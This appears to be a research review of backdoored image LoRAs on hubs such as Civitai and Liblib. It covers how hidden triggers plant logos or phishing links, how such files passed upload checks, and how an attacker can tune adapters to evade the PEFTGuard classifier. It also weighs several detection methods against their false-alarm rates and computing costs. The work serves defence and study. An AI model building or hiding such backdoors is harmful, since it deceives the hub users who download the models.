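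Most of Civitai's other recent changes concern what pictures may show. The September 2026 update to the terms of civitai.red revised its rules on sexual content, and an October update to both sites explicitly prohibited violence against minors. The hub also opened a new appeal form in October, and owners of removed models now get a direct link to it. The form would be useful if Civitai began scanning for backdoors, because scans would flag some clean LoRAs by mistake and their makers would need to appeal. The weekly notes that Releasebot reproduces for September to November 2026 mention no check on what a LoRA's weights do.

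### Liblib and the upload test

Chen and colleagues report that Liblib, much like Civitai, moderates text and images, uses hash matching to catch reposts, and does not inspect weights. Their figures for Liblib come from the summer of 2025, so the hub may have added checks since then.

Researchers uploaded LoRAs with a hidden logo or phishing link to Civitai and Liblib, and neither hub flagged any of them. The backdoors then worked on the hubs' own generators. The filters on Civitai's generator didn't stop either payload. With 100 images per setting, the phishing link appeared in 85% to 100% of triggered images and the logo in 96% to 100%, depending on the LoRA.

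This is the most direct evidence on whether current checks notice a backdoor, but it covers only part of the process. The uploads were private and Chen and colleagues deleted them right after the experiments, so no other user could review or report them. A hub may also check private files less closely than public ones. Chen and colleagues make no claim about later rescans, moderation after publication or user reports. They also left out sexual and violent payloads, because uploading them would have broken the hubs' rules. Those are the payloads that image classifiers are best placed to catch, so the result may understate what the generator checks can do.

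Chen and colleagues reported their findings twice, with examples, to the safety teams at both hubs. Both hubs acknowledged the reports, but neither gave a detailed plan for a fix. The paper recommends that hubs test LoRAs in an isolated environment, track which LoRAs went into a merged one, and scan weights for signs of tampering.

### Backdoors and undisclosed content in public use

Lyu, Chen, Liu and their colleagues made the backdoored image LoRAs they studied themselves, and the malicious files in Düzgün's scan were language models. None of this work confirms a case of a backdoored image LoRA in public use.

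If a popular LoRA drew phishing links in response to a common word, many people would see them, and somebody would probably complain in public. A lack of such complaints would be moderate evidence that this kind of backdoor is rare among widely used LoRAs. It would be almost no evidence about backdoors triggered by a secret key, since the people who know the key have no reason to reveal it and a hub could host many such files without anyone noticing.

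Models that target real people are a more ordinary moderation problem than backdoors, and a much better documented one. Qiu and colleagues cite a study of 221,304 model assets on Civitai, of which 33,804 (15.27%) were flagged as targeting real people. Many of the models' pages may have disclosed this, so the figure isn't an estimate of undisclosed content. It does show how much material a hub has to review in addition to checking for backdoors.

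Bans may make some of this material harder to find. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users organised to save the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Anyone who wants to keep such a model on a hub that bans it has a reason to leave the person's name off the page and choose harmless sample images.

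Qiu and colleagues study LoRAs whose pages omit their main subject. Such a LoRA differs from a backdoored one because it has only one purpose, which its maker has concealed. But a hub that could infer a LoRA's subject from its weights would have some of the tools it needs to find triggers. Given the numbers, undisclosed subjects are probably a stronger reason than backdoors for a hub to build these tools.

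### Editing the file instead of checking it

A hub could also change a LoRA before publishing it. With *LoRAShield*, the hub edits the cross-attention weights so that the text vectors for concepts the owner has prohibited produce the same output as harmless ones. A penalty on the size of the edit protects the LoRA's normal use. *LoRAShield* shares six authors with the PoisonLoRA paper, and the secret-key version of the PoisonLoRA attack is almost the same edit in reverse.

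The edit needs no images and takes about 14 seconds per LoRA. In the same comparison, methods for removing a concept from a full model took between about six minutes and eight hours each. Civitai reported about 875 public uploads a day for 2024. Editing that many LoRAs would take around three and a half hours of computing a day, so processing the weights of every upload is feasible, at least with a method this fast.

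*LoRAShield* assumes an honest owner who wants to prevent misuse, though. The maker of a backdoored LoRA wouldn't name the payload, so the hub would have to apply its own list of banned concepts to every file. Even then, whether this worked would probably depend on the attack. MasqLoRA gives its trigger nearly the same text vector as the target, so blocking the target in cross-attention should block the trigger too. A PoisonLoRA key has its own text vector, so an edit aimed at the vectors for banned words might not disable it. Logos and web addresses would be even harder to block, since a hub can't list every brand and link in advance.

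## Classifying a LoRA from its weights

A hub could train a classifier on the weights of many LoRAs known to be clean and many known to be backdoored, then run it on every new upload. The classifier would learn what backdoored files have in common, so the hub would not have to list payloads in advance. Each check would take little compute because it doesn't require guessing a trigger or generating images.

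Chen and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published test of a trained, weight-based backdoor classifier on image LoRAs. Six of the seven versions they tried caught every backdoored LoRA, but even the best of those six flagged about a third of the clean ones, which is far too many for a hub.

### How PEFTGuard works

The classifier came from *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on adapters for language models. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

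PEFTGuard has to be trained on examples of clean and backdoored adapters. In most of their experiments, Sun and colleagues made 250 of each, all of the same rank, and used 80% of them to train the classifier and the rest to test it. They trained the backdoored adapters on the same kind of text as the clean ones, except that some examples contained a trigger and an unwanted answer.

The next step puts every adapter into the same shape. The size of a LoRA's matrices A and B depends on the rank, so a network built for rank-16 files couldn't read rank-128 files. PEFTGuard multiplies the two to get the full weight change ΔW, which has the same shape at any rank. Multiplying also removes an ambiguity. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

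(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so two files can hold quite different numbers in A and B and still change the model in exactly the same way. A classifier that read A and B directly would have to learn to ignore such differences.

PEFTGuard then stacks the matrices like the colour channels of an image. Sun and colleagues mostly used the changes to the query and value matrices in each attention layer, which gives 2L channels for a model with L layers. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, has 64 channels of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter.

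A small neural network takes the stack of matrices as input. Its first layer is convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the matrices and condenses them. Fully connected layers then output 1 for backdoored or 0 for clean. In one test, accuracy fell from 98% to 50% when simple averaging replaced the convolution, and to 89% when a layer that kept only the largest values replaced it. The signal is therefore probably in particular entries or local patterns, which averaging obscures.

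PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on language-model adapters when the training and test adapters came from the same attack and the same fine-tuning method. A version trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2,048. Sun and colleagues got similar scores on adapters for an image classifier and a visual question-answering model, but they didn't test adapters for a model that generates images.

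Stacking is harder for image generators. The matrices in Llama-2-7B's stack all have the same shape, but the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has cross-attention layers of three widths (320, 640 and 1,280), so its matrices don't fit into one block without padding or resizing. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they handled this. PEFTGuard's network also accepts only one input size, so a hub would need a separate classifier for each family of base models, each with its own backdoored examples. These training sets may not have to be large, since 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy on one language-model dataset.

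### The test on image LoRAs

Chen and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 200 clean and 200 backdoored image LoRAs. They then tested it on two sets of 100 LoRAs, each half clean. The backdoored LoRAs in one set had the same payload as in training, while those in the other had payloads the classifier had not seen. Each row of the table is for a separate classifier that took only the listed weight changes as input.

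| Weight changes read | Accuracy, same payload | Accuracy, new payload | Backdoored LoRAs caught in each test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 50% | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| Keys | 84% | 78% | 50 of 50 |
| Values | 84% | 74% | 50 of 50 |
| Queries and keys | 84% | 78% | 50 of 50 |
| Queries and values | 84% | 72% | 50 of 50 |
| Keys and values | 76% | 62% | 50 of 50 |
| Queries, keys and values | 82% | 68% | 50 of 50 |

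The version that read only queries classified every LoRA as clean, so it detected no backdoors despite scoring 50%. Plots of the features PEFTGuard extracted show a similar pattern. Clean and backdoored LoRAs are thoroughly mixed when it reads only queries, but they form two fairly distinct clusters when it reads keys or values, most clearly when the payload is familiar.

A likely explanation is that only keys and values depend on the prompt. A hidden trigger is part of the prompt, so the backdoor has to change how those weights process it. PEFTGuard's results on language models fit this account, since a version that read only queries scored 100%, and in a language model the queries also come from text. PoisonLoRA's secret-key attack fits too, because it edits only keys and values. If the test set consisted of such files, their query weights would be identical to those of the original LoRAs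 and would contain no trace of the backdoor.

This is an interpretation, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which version of their attack they used here. The table also shows that keys and values together scored lower than either alone, although the combined input includes both. The gap on familiar payloads comes from only eight clean LoRAs, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for it.

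All seven versions use only attention weights, so they would miss a backdoor confined to the text encoder, like the one Li and colleagues built.

### From accuracy to false alarms

Accuracy was 84%, but all of the errors were clean LoRAs classified as backdoored. The counts for the version that read keys are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same payload: 50 backdoored LoRAs | 50 | 0 |
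| Same payload: 50 clean LoRAs | 16 | 34 |
| New payload: 50 backdoored LoRAs | 50 | 0 |
| New payload: 50 clean LoRAs | 22 | 28 |

The scanner's false positive rate, the share of clean LoRAs it flags, was 32% (16 of 50) in the first test and 44% (22 of 50) in the second. The worst version, which read keys and values together, flagged 76% (38 of 50) in the second test.

Half of the test set was backdoored, unlike the uploads on a hub. If one LoRA in 1,000 had a backdoor, a classifier with a 32% false-positive rate would flag the one backdoored file and about 320 of the 999 clean ones in every 1,000 uploads. A flagged file would then have roughly a 0.3% chance of being backdoored. At the 44% false-positive rate, there would be about 440 false alarms for each real backdoor. Based on Civitai's 2024 figure of about 875 public uploads a day, the 32% rate would produce about 280 false alarms daily.

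The rate of one backdoor in 1,000 LoRAs is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement is in the hub survey by Africa and colleagues. Among the 13,224 LoRAs with detailed training records, 22 (0.2%) combined a rare trigger word with regularisation, which is extra training on ordinary pictures that keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. That combination would suit a backdoor, but DreamBooth uses it too, so most or all of the 22 may be clean. The count also misses backdoors that use common words. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there would be about 3,200 false alarms for each real backdoor.

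The false positive rate a hub could tolerate depends on what it does with flagged files. If moderators have to examine each one, the hub might want no more than one false alarm per real backdoor, which requires a rate of about 0.1% if one LoRA in 1,000 is backdoored. If flagged files go to a slower automatic check, ten false alarms per backdoor might be acceptable, and the rate could be 1%. PEFTGuard's best result on image LoRAs had a false positive rate of 32%, which is 32 times the looser target. It might still save some work as a first filter, because it cleared the other 68% of clean LoRAs without missing a backdoored one.

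The hub could also raise the score at which the classifier flags a file, which would reduce false alarms but might miss some backdoors. Chen and colleagues report results at a single threshold, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. Sun and colleagues' results show that the choice of threshold can matter a great deal. In one of their tests on an unfamiliar kind of trigger, accuracy was only 64%, but the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen backdoored file above a randomly chosen clean one) was 0.965. The classifier ranked the files almost correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Since PEFTGuard caught all the backdoored image LoRAs, there may be room to raise its threshold.

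The measured rates are also imprecise because each test included so few clean LoRAs. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 46% for 16 false alarms in 50, and about 31% to 58% for 22 in 50. These intervals overlap, so the apparent drop in accuracy on new payloads could be partly due to chance. Although the classifier caught all 50 backdoored LoRAs, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

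Testing whether a classifier is good enough would take many more clean files. If a classifier flags none of n clean LoRAs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean LoRAs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Hubs have enough ordinary LoRAs to run this test easily, although a few of the files might be backdoored.

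### What the classifier may have learned

A classifier will use any difference between the two groups in its training data, even one unrelated to backdoors. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes two misleading signals in the weights of image LoRAs. One comes from the training process, including the rank, the learning rate and the overall size of the weight changes. The other comes from the quirks of the particular set of pictures used for training.

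They trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the rank, learning rate and other settings so that a classifier couldn't use these to tell the two groups apart. They then tested classifiers on LoRAs from datasets left out of training. On some base models, a classifier that read compressed raw weights did better than their proposed method, but they concluded that it was relying on dataset identity. A classifier trained on raw weights can therefore score well for the wrong reason even in a careful experiment.

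Chen and colleagues don't say how they assembled the clean and backdoored sets for PEFTGuard, so the same doubt applies to their result. In their other experiments, the backdoored LoRAs had rank 128. The seven popular Civitai LoRAs they started from ranged from 18 to 144 megabytes, which would correspond to ranks from about 16 to 128 if all seven changed the same layers. Multiplying B by A gives every file the same shape but doesn't hide the rank, because a rank-16 product contains at most 16 independent directions and a rank-128 product can contain 128. If the clean set had mixed ranks and the backdoored set didn't, PEFTGuard could have learned to recognise rank 128.

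The classifier could also have learned to recognise the original LoRAs. If all of the backdoored files came from those seven, each original would account for dozens of them, and the test set would contain near-copies of files in the training set.

The failure of the version that read only queries is some evidence that PEFTGuard did not rely on a LoRA's rank, style or subject. A LoRA usually has the same rank in its queries as in its keys and values, and its style or subject affects all three, so a classifier that relied on any of these should have done better on queries alone. The result suggests that PEFTGuard found something specific to keys and values, although the query-only version may have failed to train.

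A classifier trained on LoRAs with secret-key backdoors could learn to detect any rewriting of keys and values, whatever its purpose, rather than the backdoor itself. This would explain why PEFTGuard detected every LoRA with an unfamiliar payload. It would also mean that PEFTGuard might flag harmless edits, such as the protective ones that *LoRAShield* makes to cross-attention weights. A better experiment would pair each backdoored LoRA with a clean one of the same origin and rank that had gone through the same process with a harmless target. If the classifier also flagged the clean LoRAs, it would be detecting the process rather than the backdoor.

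Every version of the detector that worked at all caught all 50 backdoored LoRAs with new payloads, so the figures don't support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a payload it had not seen. The whole drop on new payloads came from additional false alarms on clean files. A change of payload shouldn't affect clean LoRAs, so either the second test used different clean files or the classifier differed between tests.

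Chen and colleagues didn't try an unfamiliar attack method, which would be a harder test than an unfamiliar payload. All their backdoored LoRAs came from PoisonLoRA, while MasqLoRA, for example, works largely through the text encoder. On language-model adapters, PEFTGuard transferred poorly between kinds of trigger. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four kinds and tested it on each of the other three, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Training on three kinds at once, with a modified training method and an average of several classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A hub that wanted to use PEFTGuard would therefore need to train it on backdoored LoRAs from several attacks.

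The fine-tuning method can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as the attack does. Sun and colleagues trained a version of PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRAs and tested it on adapters from AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each layer during training. The AUC was 0.000, so the classifier scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing ranks leave a different pattern. Image LoRAs are also made with different training programs. Africa and colleagues traced 45% of the files in their survey to one program and 21% to another, and the rest were a mixture. A classifier whose clean examples all came from one program might do badly on LoRAs from the others.

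Attackers could also adjust backdoored adapters to evade detection. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who does this using a copy of PEFTGuard trained on the same data. In one test, 65% of the adjusted adapters passed as clean and still did their ordinary task as well as before, although the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.9% to 79%. Stronger adjustments fooled the classifier every time but cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half. Adding random noise to the adapters never fooled it. These results favour keeping a hub's classifier training data private, since the attacker's copy depended on having the same data.

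### Other models that read image LoRAs

Several other projects have trained models on the weights of image LoRAs to find out what a LoRA depicts. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) grouped 3,360 LoRAs by artistic style, across 140 styles, from their weights alone. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained models to predict how well a Stable Diffusion LoRA's images will match their prompts and whether the person it depicts has facial hair. *W2T* (2026) recovered similar attributes from LoRAs trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. None of these projects tests for backdoors, but together they show that a good deal can be learned about a LoRA's training pictures from its weights.

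The method of Africa and colleagues is the closest to what a hub would need, and they took the most care over misleading signals. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece works like the idealised rank-one LoRA described earlier, with v as the cue direction, u as the direction added to the output and σ as the size. Africa and colleagues keep only u₁, the output direction of the strongest piece, from each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This gives 12,480 numbers per LoRA, which a simple classifier can handle. Because u₁ has a fixed length, multiplying all of a LoRA's weights by a constant doesn't change it.

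They trained 957 LoRAs on seven categories of harmless subject, such as faces, birds and textures, with random ranks, learning rates and optimisers. A classifier that read u₁ identified the category with an average AUC of 0.976. Classifiers that used the same numbers to predict the rank, learning rate or optimiser performed at chance (0.51, 0.55 and 0.43). The PEFTGuard test on image LoRAs lacked this kind of control.

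The categories came from different datasets, so dataset identity could still have helped the classifier. To rule this out, Africa and colleagues trained another set of LoRAs on faces from a single dataset and tested whether the classifier could tell children, youths and adults apart. The AUC was 0.993. They got similar results on SDXL and FLUX, with a separate classifier for each.

A cruder set of features, the overall size of the weight change in each layer (16 numbers per LoRA), identified the category with an AUC of 0.850. Size therefore also depends on what an image LoRA depicts, which could mislead anyone using it to detect backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used size to detect backdoors in LoRAs for language models.

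For backdoors, the method of Africa and colleagues has two limitations. First, it recognises only categories it was trained on. A hub could train it to look for sexual content, using legal examples, but not for every possible logo or web address. Second, u₁ describes the strongest change in each layer, which in a backdoored LoRA will usually be the advertised style or subject, while the payload may lie in a weaker direction. Reading the top three output directions instead of one raised the AUC only from 0.979 to 0.985, but each LoRA in that test had a single subject, so the extra directions had little to add. Africa and colleagues report that a LoRA's training subject was still partly recoverable when it was hidden behind a trigger, which might be enough to prioritise files for closer inspection.

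Suriyakumar and colleagues propose Gaussian probing, an alternative that measures what a LoRA does inside the model instead of reading its weights. They load the LoRA, run the denoiser on random noise without a prompt, and record a middle layer's activations at each step. They average these activations over many noise samples (1,024 in their main experiment) and feed the result to a classifier. Gaussian probing never produces a viewable image, which matters for material that is illegal to generate. However, each sample takes nearly as much computation as generating an image, because the method skips only the final decoding step. Africa and colleagues found that u₁ did about as well on their own benchmark with much less computation.

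Gaussian probing is also poorly suited to detecting hidden triggers. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed it to find LoRAs trained directly on harmful images, which affect the model's output whatever the prompt. A well-made backdoor has almost no effect until its trigger appears, and Gaussian probing uses no prompt that could contain the trigger.

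## Searching for the trigger by generating images

A scanner can load a LoRA, enter prompts and inspect the images, as a user would, instead of probing the LoRA without a prompt. With enough prompts and some way to recognise a suspicious image, it might find the trigger without knowing what the payload is.

Chen and colleagues tried this and looked for two signs that a prompt contains the trigger. First, the LoRA's images should be unlike those the base model makes from the same prompt, because the payload replaces some of what the prompt describes. Second, the LoRA's images should be nearly identical to one another, even though each starts from different random noise, because they all contain the same payload.

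A trigger that turns every picture into the same cat would show both of these signs clearly. The signs would be faint for a trigger that adds a small logo to a shirt, because it changes little of the picture.

### Why gradients are little help with words

Trigger inversion is a standard way to recover a hidden trigger, usually a patch of pixels, from an image classifier. The defender starts with a random patch and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to push the classifier towards one answer, until a small patch forces that answer. Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse apply the same idea to diffusion models, but Liu and Zhang point out that these methods mainly target triggers in the image or the starting noise. Like a pixel patch, the image and noise consist of numbers that can be changed gradually.

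A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, which has 49,408 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 120 trillion sequences of three tokens. A gradient gives the direction in which to move a token's vector, but the improved vector usually matches no token, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect. Computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps also takes a lot of memory and computation.

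Gradient descent also needs a target to optimize toward, and a hub doesn't know what the payload is. PEZ, a gradient-based method, can recover a prompt from example images of a concept. In a comparison by Qiu and colleagues, it ranked second of six methods at finding prompts that reveal a LoRA's subject, but it was the only one given pictures of the subject in advance. So gradients can work on discrete prompts when the searcher already has images of what the prompt should produce.

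Chen and colleagues therefore chose a black-box search, which tries prompts and scores the results without computing gradients. They note that such searches often outperform gradient-based ones, but the two papers they cite are about jailbreaking language models, which is weak evidence for image models. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) list drawbacks of the alternatives too. Evolutionary search over tokens treats unrelated tokens as equally close, and a search guided by a language model needs a separate call to that model for every candidate.

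### How the evolutionary search works

The search follows an earlier paper, *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark* (Sharma, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which was submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. An activation key is a prompt that makes a LoRA show what it has learned. According to Liu and Zhang, the paper finds these keys by repeatedly generating images, which takes a lot of computation, and aims to uncover hidden concepts rather than backdoors. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Chen and colleagues report how often the method succeeded.

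Chen and colleagues first build a vocabulary from common nouns and adjectives in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. They add the tags that training software may have recorded in the LoRA file, because an attacker may have left the trigger among them. For the many files without this record, the search uses only the common words.

The search then draws 20 prompts of up to three words. For each prompt, it generates ten images with the base model alone and ten with the LoRA loaded at full strength. The base model was DreamShaper, a community variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each image took 25 denoising steps. CLIP converts every image into a vector. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way.

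Three averages go into a prompt's score:

- S is the similarity between the base model's images and the LoRA's images.
- D_LoRA is the distance between the LoRA's own images, which is low when they look alike.
- D_base is the distance between the base model's own images.

The score is

F = tanh(1.0 × (1 − S) − 1.5 × D_LoRA + 1.3 × D_base)

The last term penalises prompts that break both models, for example by making them produce only black images. The tanh function maps the total to between −1 and 1 without changing the prompts' ranking. Chen and colleagues chose the three weights by experiment.

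For example, suppose a prompt has S = 0.45, D_LoRA = 0.05 and D_base = 0.35. The total is 0.55 − 0.075 + 0.455 = 0.93, and the score is tanh(0.93), or about 0.73. The table compares this prompt with three others. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Invented case | S | D_LoRA | D_base | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt, no trigger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
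| Trigger that replaces the whole picture | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Trigger that adds a small logo | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Vague prompt, clean LoRA with a very strong style | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Under this formula, a clean LoRA can score higher than a backdoored one. A vague prompt raises D_base because the base model generates something different each time, while a LoRA with a strong style generates similar images whatever the prompt.

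After scoring the 20 prompts, the search keeps the best ones and combines pairs of them into new prompts, favouring words from the better parent. Mutation then replaces, adds or removes a word. Replacements come from the 3,000 words whose vectors in the base model's text encoder are closest to the original. This partly answers the objection about unrelated tokens, although some of the 3,000 may be only loosely related to the original. Mutation changes low-scoring prompts more than high-scoring ones. If the prompts become too similar, the search adds random ones.

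The search ends after 200 generations, or sooner if a prompt's score passes a threshold, in which case that prompt becomes a candidate trigger. The published settings don't include a value for the threshold.

This kind of search works only if a nearly correct prompt scores better than a completely wrong one. When a backdoor has a low accidental activation rate, most prompts without the trigger produce no payload, so their scores give the search little guidance. Liu and Zhang found that a trigger's neighbours often set off the payload too, which helps somewhat because the search has more prompts it can find. But until it tries one of those neighbours, differences in score come from other things, such as the LoRA's style.

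### What the search found

Chen and colleagues ran the search on two poisoned copies of a LoRA that imitates the fantasy landscapes of the artist Artem Chebokha. The payload was a sportswear logo in one copy and a phishing link in the other, and each trigger was a common word. In both runs, the best score rose quickly for about 50 generations and then levelled off.

The search never found either trigger, although both were in its vocabulary. For the logo, the best early prompt was "circumstance, love, stupid", which scored 0.843, and the final prompt was "stupid, issue, spare", which scored 0.898. For the phishing link, the final prompt was "recovery, beating, statistics", which scored 0.904.

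Chen and colleagues argue that the final prompts still exposed the backdoors. With the logo LoRA, the prompt produced people in casual, street-style clothes, which they consider close to the trigger's meaning, even though none of the three words concerns clothing. This is weak evidence, because they don't report a logo in the images and people in casual clothes are common in generated pictures.

The evidence from the phishing LoRA is better. Its images contained bits of text and graphic overlays, and one had a broken block of text resembling the web address the attackers had planted. However, the word "statistics" could plausibly make an image model draw charts and garbled lettering without any backdoor. Generating images from the same prompt with the clean original LoRA would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues show only the poisoned LoRA's images.

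They also write that the search would be certain to find the exact trigger given unlimited time, because the trigger's tokens are in the vocabulary. The search would eventually try the trigger, but would identify it only if it scored higher than everything else, and the appendix doesn't give the true triggers' scores. The logo's trigger is at a disadvantage because the logo covers only a small part of each image, and because the trigger is an ordinary word for a type of clothing, so the base model should draw fairly similar pictures for it, which lowers D_base. If the trigger scores below 0.898, the search would discard it in favour of "stupid, issue, spare" however long it ran.

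In the main experiments, the phishing LoRA's hidden trigger produced the link in only 10.8% of images unless the prompt also included the LoRA's advertised trigger word. A search that tried the hidden trigger alone would have about a 32% chance of getting no link in any of its ten images. Even if one image contained the link, the averages would mostly reflect the other nine. Adding the advertised word to every prompt, for both the base model and the LoRA, would make the search much more likely to succeed on files like this one.

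Both triggers were also the kind that is easier to find. Chen and colleagues did not report running the search on their LoRAs triggered by secret keys, which are password-like strings. A vocabulary of common nouns and adjectives doesn't contain such strings, so the search could succeed only if the file's recorded tags included the key or an ordinary word happened to have a similar effect.

### No clean LoRA for comparison

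Chen and colleagues do not report running the search on a clean LoRA, so its false positive rate is unknown and there is no baseline for interpreting a score of 0.9. PEFTGuard's false positive rate on image LoRAs has been measured, and was about a third at best.

A clean LoRA could well score highly too. Chen and colleagues observe that the images from the final prompts kept the Chebokha style, although the prompts didn't contain the LoRA's advertised trigger word. The unpoisoned original would probably do the same. Given three unconnected words, the base model might draw almost anything, while the LoRA would keep drawing in one style, and that combination raises the score. A LoRA that has overfitted, meaning that it reproduces its few training pictures too closely, would keep to its style even more strongly. The two scores near 0.9 might therefore measure the LoRA's style more than its backdoor.

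A proper test would run the search on the clean original and many other clean LoRAs, then check how far the backdoored LoRAs' scores stood out. This would take a lot of compute, because showing a false positive rate below 1% requires about 300 clean LoRAs and each search takes more than a day.

A hub can also look for the payload itself in the images. Chen and colleagues tested their automatic judges on 500 human-labelled images. The judges recognised 97.8% of the images with phishing links, 96.5% of those with logos, 99.0% of the bloody ones and 85.8% of the sexual ones. Almost all of the labelled images contained the payload, though, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms, which matter most when nearly every file is clean. The payload also has to be specified in advance. Zheng and Fang's method, EmbGA, might help because it takes a set of images and searches for words describing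 content that their prompt didn't mention. A hub could use it to name an unexpected object after a search had turned up suspicious images, but it doesn't find the trigger.

### Searches for a LoRA's main subject

Qiu and colleagues offer more evidence on how well such searches work, from the related problem of discovering a LoRA's main subject when its page doesn't disclose it. Three of the four researchers also worked on the activation-key submission. The team adapted four existing methods that look for differences between models or between sets of images, and none of these methods was given the subject in advance.

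They measured the average distance between the images generated from each method's prompt and reference images of the true subject. In a separate test, they counted a distance of 0.3 or less as a match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRAs of real people, invented people and anime characters, the averages were 0.383 for VisDiff, 0.435 for DriftScope, 0.475 for CompCon and 0.509 for an adapted discrete prompt search. PEZ, which had example pictures, averaged 0.183, and their own method averaged 0.114.

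The four adapted methods were designed for other tasks, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. But Qiu and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the methods' poor results that also applies to Chen and colleagues' score. A LoRA changes many things besides its subject, so the prompt that produces the biggest difference from the base model may not reveal what the LoRA was made to draw. A payload that the maker has confined to one word should be even harder to find this way than the LoRA's main subject.

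Their own method chooses a shortlist of prompts from the LoRA's weights and generates images only for those. It then drops any prompt for which the LoRA's images are less similar to one another than the base model's are. Comparing with the base model is fairer than using a fixed cut-off because some subjects naturally vary more than others. The method ranks the remaining prompts by how different the LoRA's images are from the base model's and by how closely they match the LoRA's images for the other shortlisted prompts.

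Agreement between prompts mattered most. Removing it raised the average distance from 0.114 to 0.208, while removing the sameness test or the comparison with the base model raised it only to 0.123 or 0.119, respectively. This makes sense for a LoRA with one subject, because many different prompts produce that subject. It is a drawback for finding backdoors, because the advertised subject will usually dominate the shortlist, and a prompt that triggers the payload will look like an outlier and fall in the ranking. A backdoor scanner would have to keep and examine the outliers.

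Qiu and colleagues designed their method to find one dominant concept, and they caution that a failed search does not show that a LoRA is harmless.

### More than a day of computing per file

The search by Chen and colleagues took more than 24 hours for 200 generations on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre GPU. With 20 prompts per generation and ten images per prompt from each of two models, it needs up to

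200 × 20 × 10 × 2 = 80,000 images

for a single LoRA. The true number may be lower, because the search could reuse the images for prompts that survive from one generation to the next. At 80,000 images a day, each takes about a second. The search used a model from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, and larger models such as SDXL and FLUX take longer per image.

At one GPU-day per file, a hub needs one GPU running around the clock for each daily upload. Civitai received about 875 public uploads a day in 2024, so it would need about 875 GPUs, which would generate up to 70 million images a day. That is more than 40 times the roughly 1.6 million images and videos that users made on the site each day that year. Stopping after 50 generations, when the scores level off, would still take about 220 GPUs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the search is too slow to screen every LoRA.

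A hub could run the search only on popular files or files that another check had flagged. With PEFTGuard as the first filter, it would still run the search on about 280 clean files a day.

For triggers that are single common words, a plain scan might be a better use of the same computing time. With 80,000 images, a hub could test 10,000 words one at a time, with four images per word from each model. The scan would try every word on the list, whereas the evolutionary search spends much of its time on variations of its best candidates so far. The logo LoRA produced its payload in 93.7% of images with the hidden trigger alone, so four images would almost certainly include it, though the hub would still have to recognise the logo as a payload. Most of the scan's images would be uninformative, because most words on the list would have no unusual effect on a given LoRA.

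## Narrowing the search without generating images

A scanner can avoid most of this rendering because it can compute a prompt's text vectors, keys and values without generating an image. Measuring how much a LoRA changes them for one word takes very little computation, so the scanner can rank thousands of words and render images only for the words with the largest changes.

### Comparing pairs of phrases

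Alongside their MasqLoRA attack, Lyu and colleagues propose a test they call systematic semantic probing. It pairs the LoRA's subject with the same subject plus an ordinary word, such as "car" and "cool car". The scanner measures how similar the two phrases are in the base model, measures again with the LoRA loaded, and compares the results:

drop = cos_base("car", "cool car") − cos_LoRA("car", "cool car")

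Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two phrases' vectors. Suppose the base model gives 0.90. A clean car LoRA might give 0.88, a drop of 0.02, while a LoRA that has turned "cool car" into an alias for "cat" might give 0.25, a drop of 0.65. (These numbers are invented.)

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the drop that set MasqLoRA apart from a clean LoRA appeared in both the text encoder and the denoiser.

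Lyu and colleagues offer this as a starting point for automated audits, but they give no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate, and no results on SDXL. MasqLoRA is also an easy case because its training deliberately pushes the trigger's vector away from the subject's, so a large drop mostly confirms that the attack worked as designed.

The test also depends on choosing the right pairs. Lyu and colleagues reason that attackers will prefer common words to obscure symbols, so an auditor should focus on everyday words related to the LoRA's subject. This approach suits triggers meant for unsuspecting users, but a list of common adjectives would not include a secret trigger known only to the attacker.

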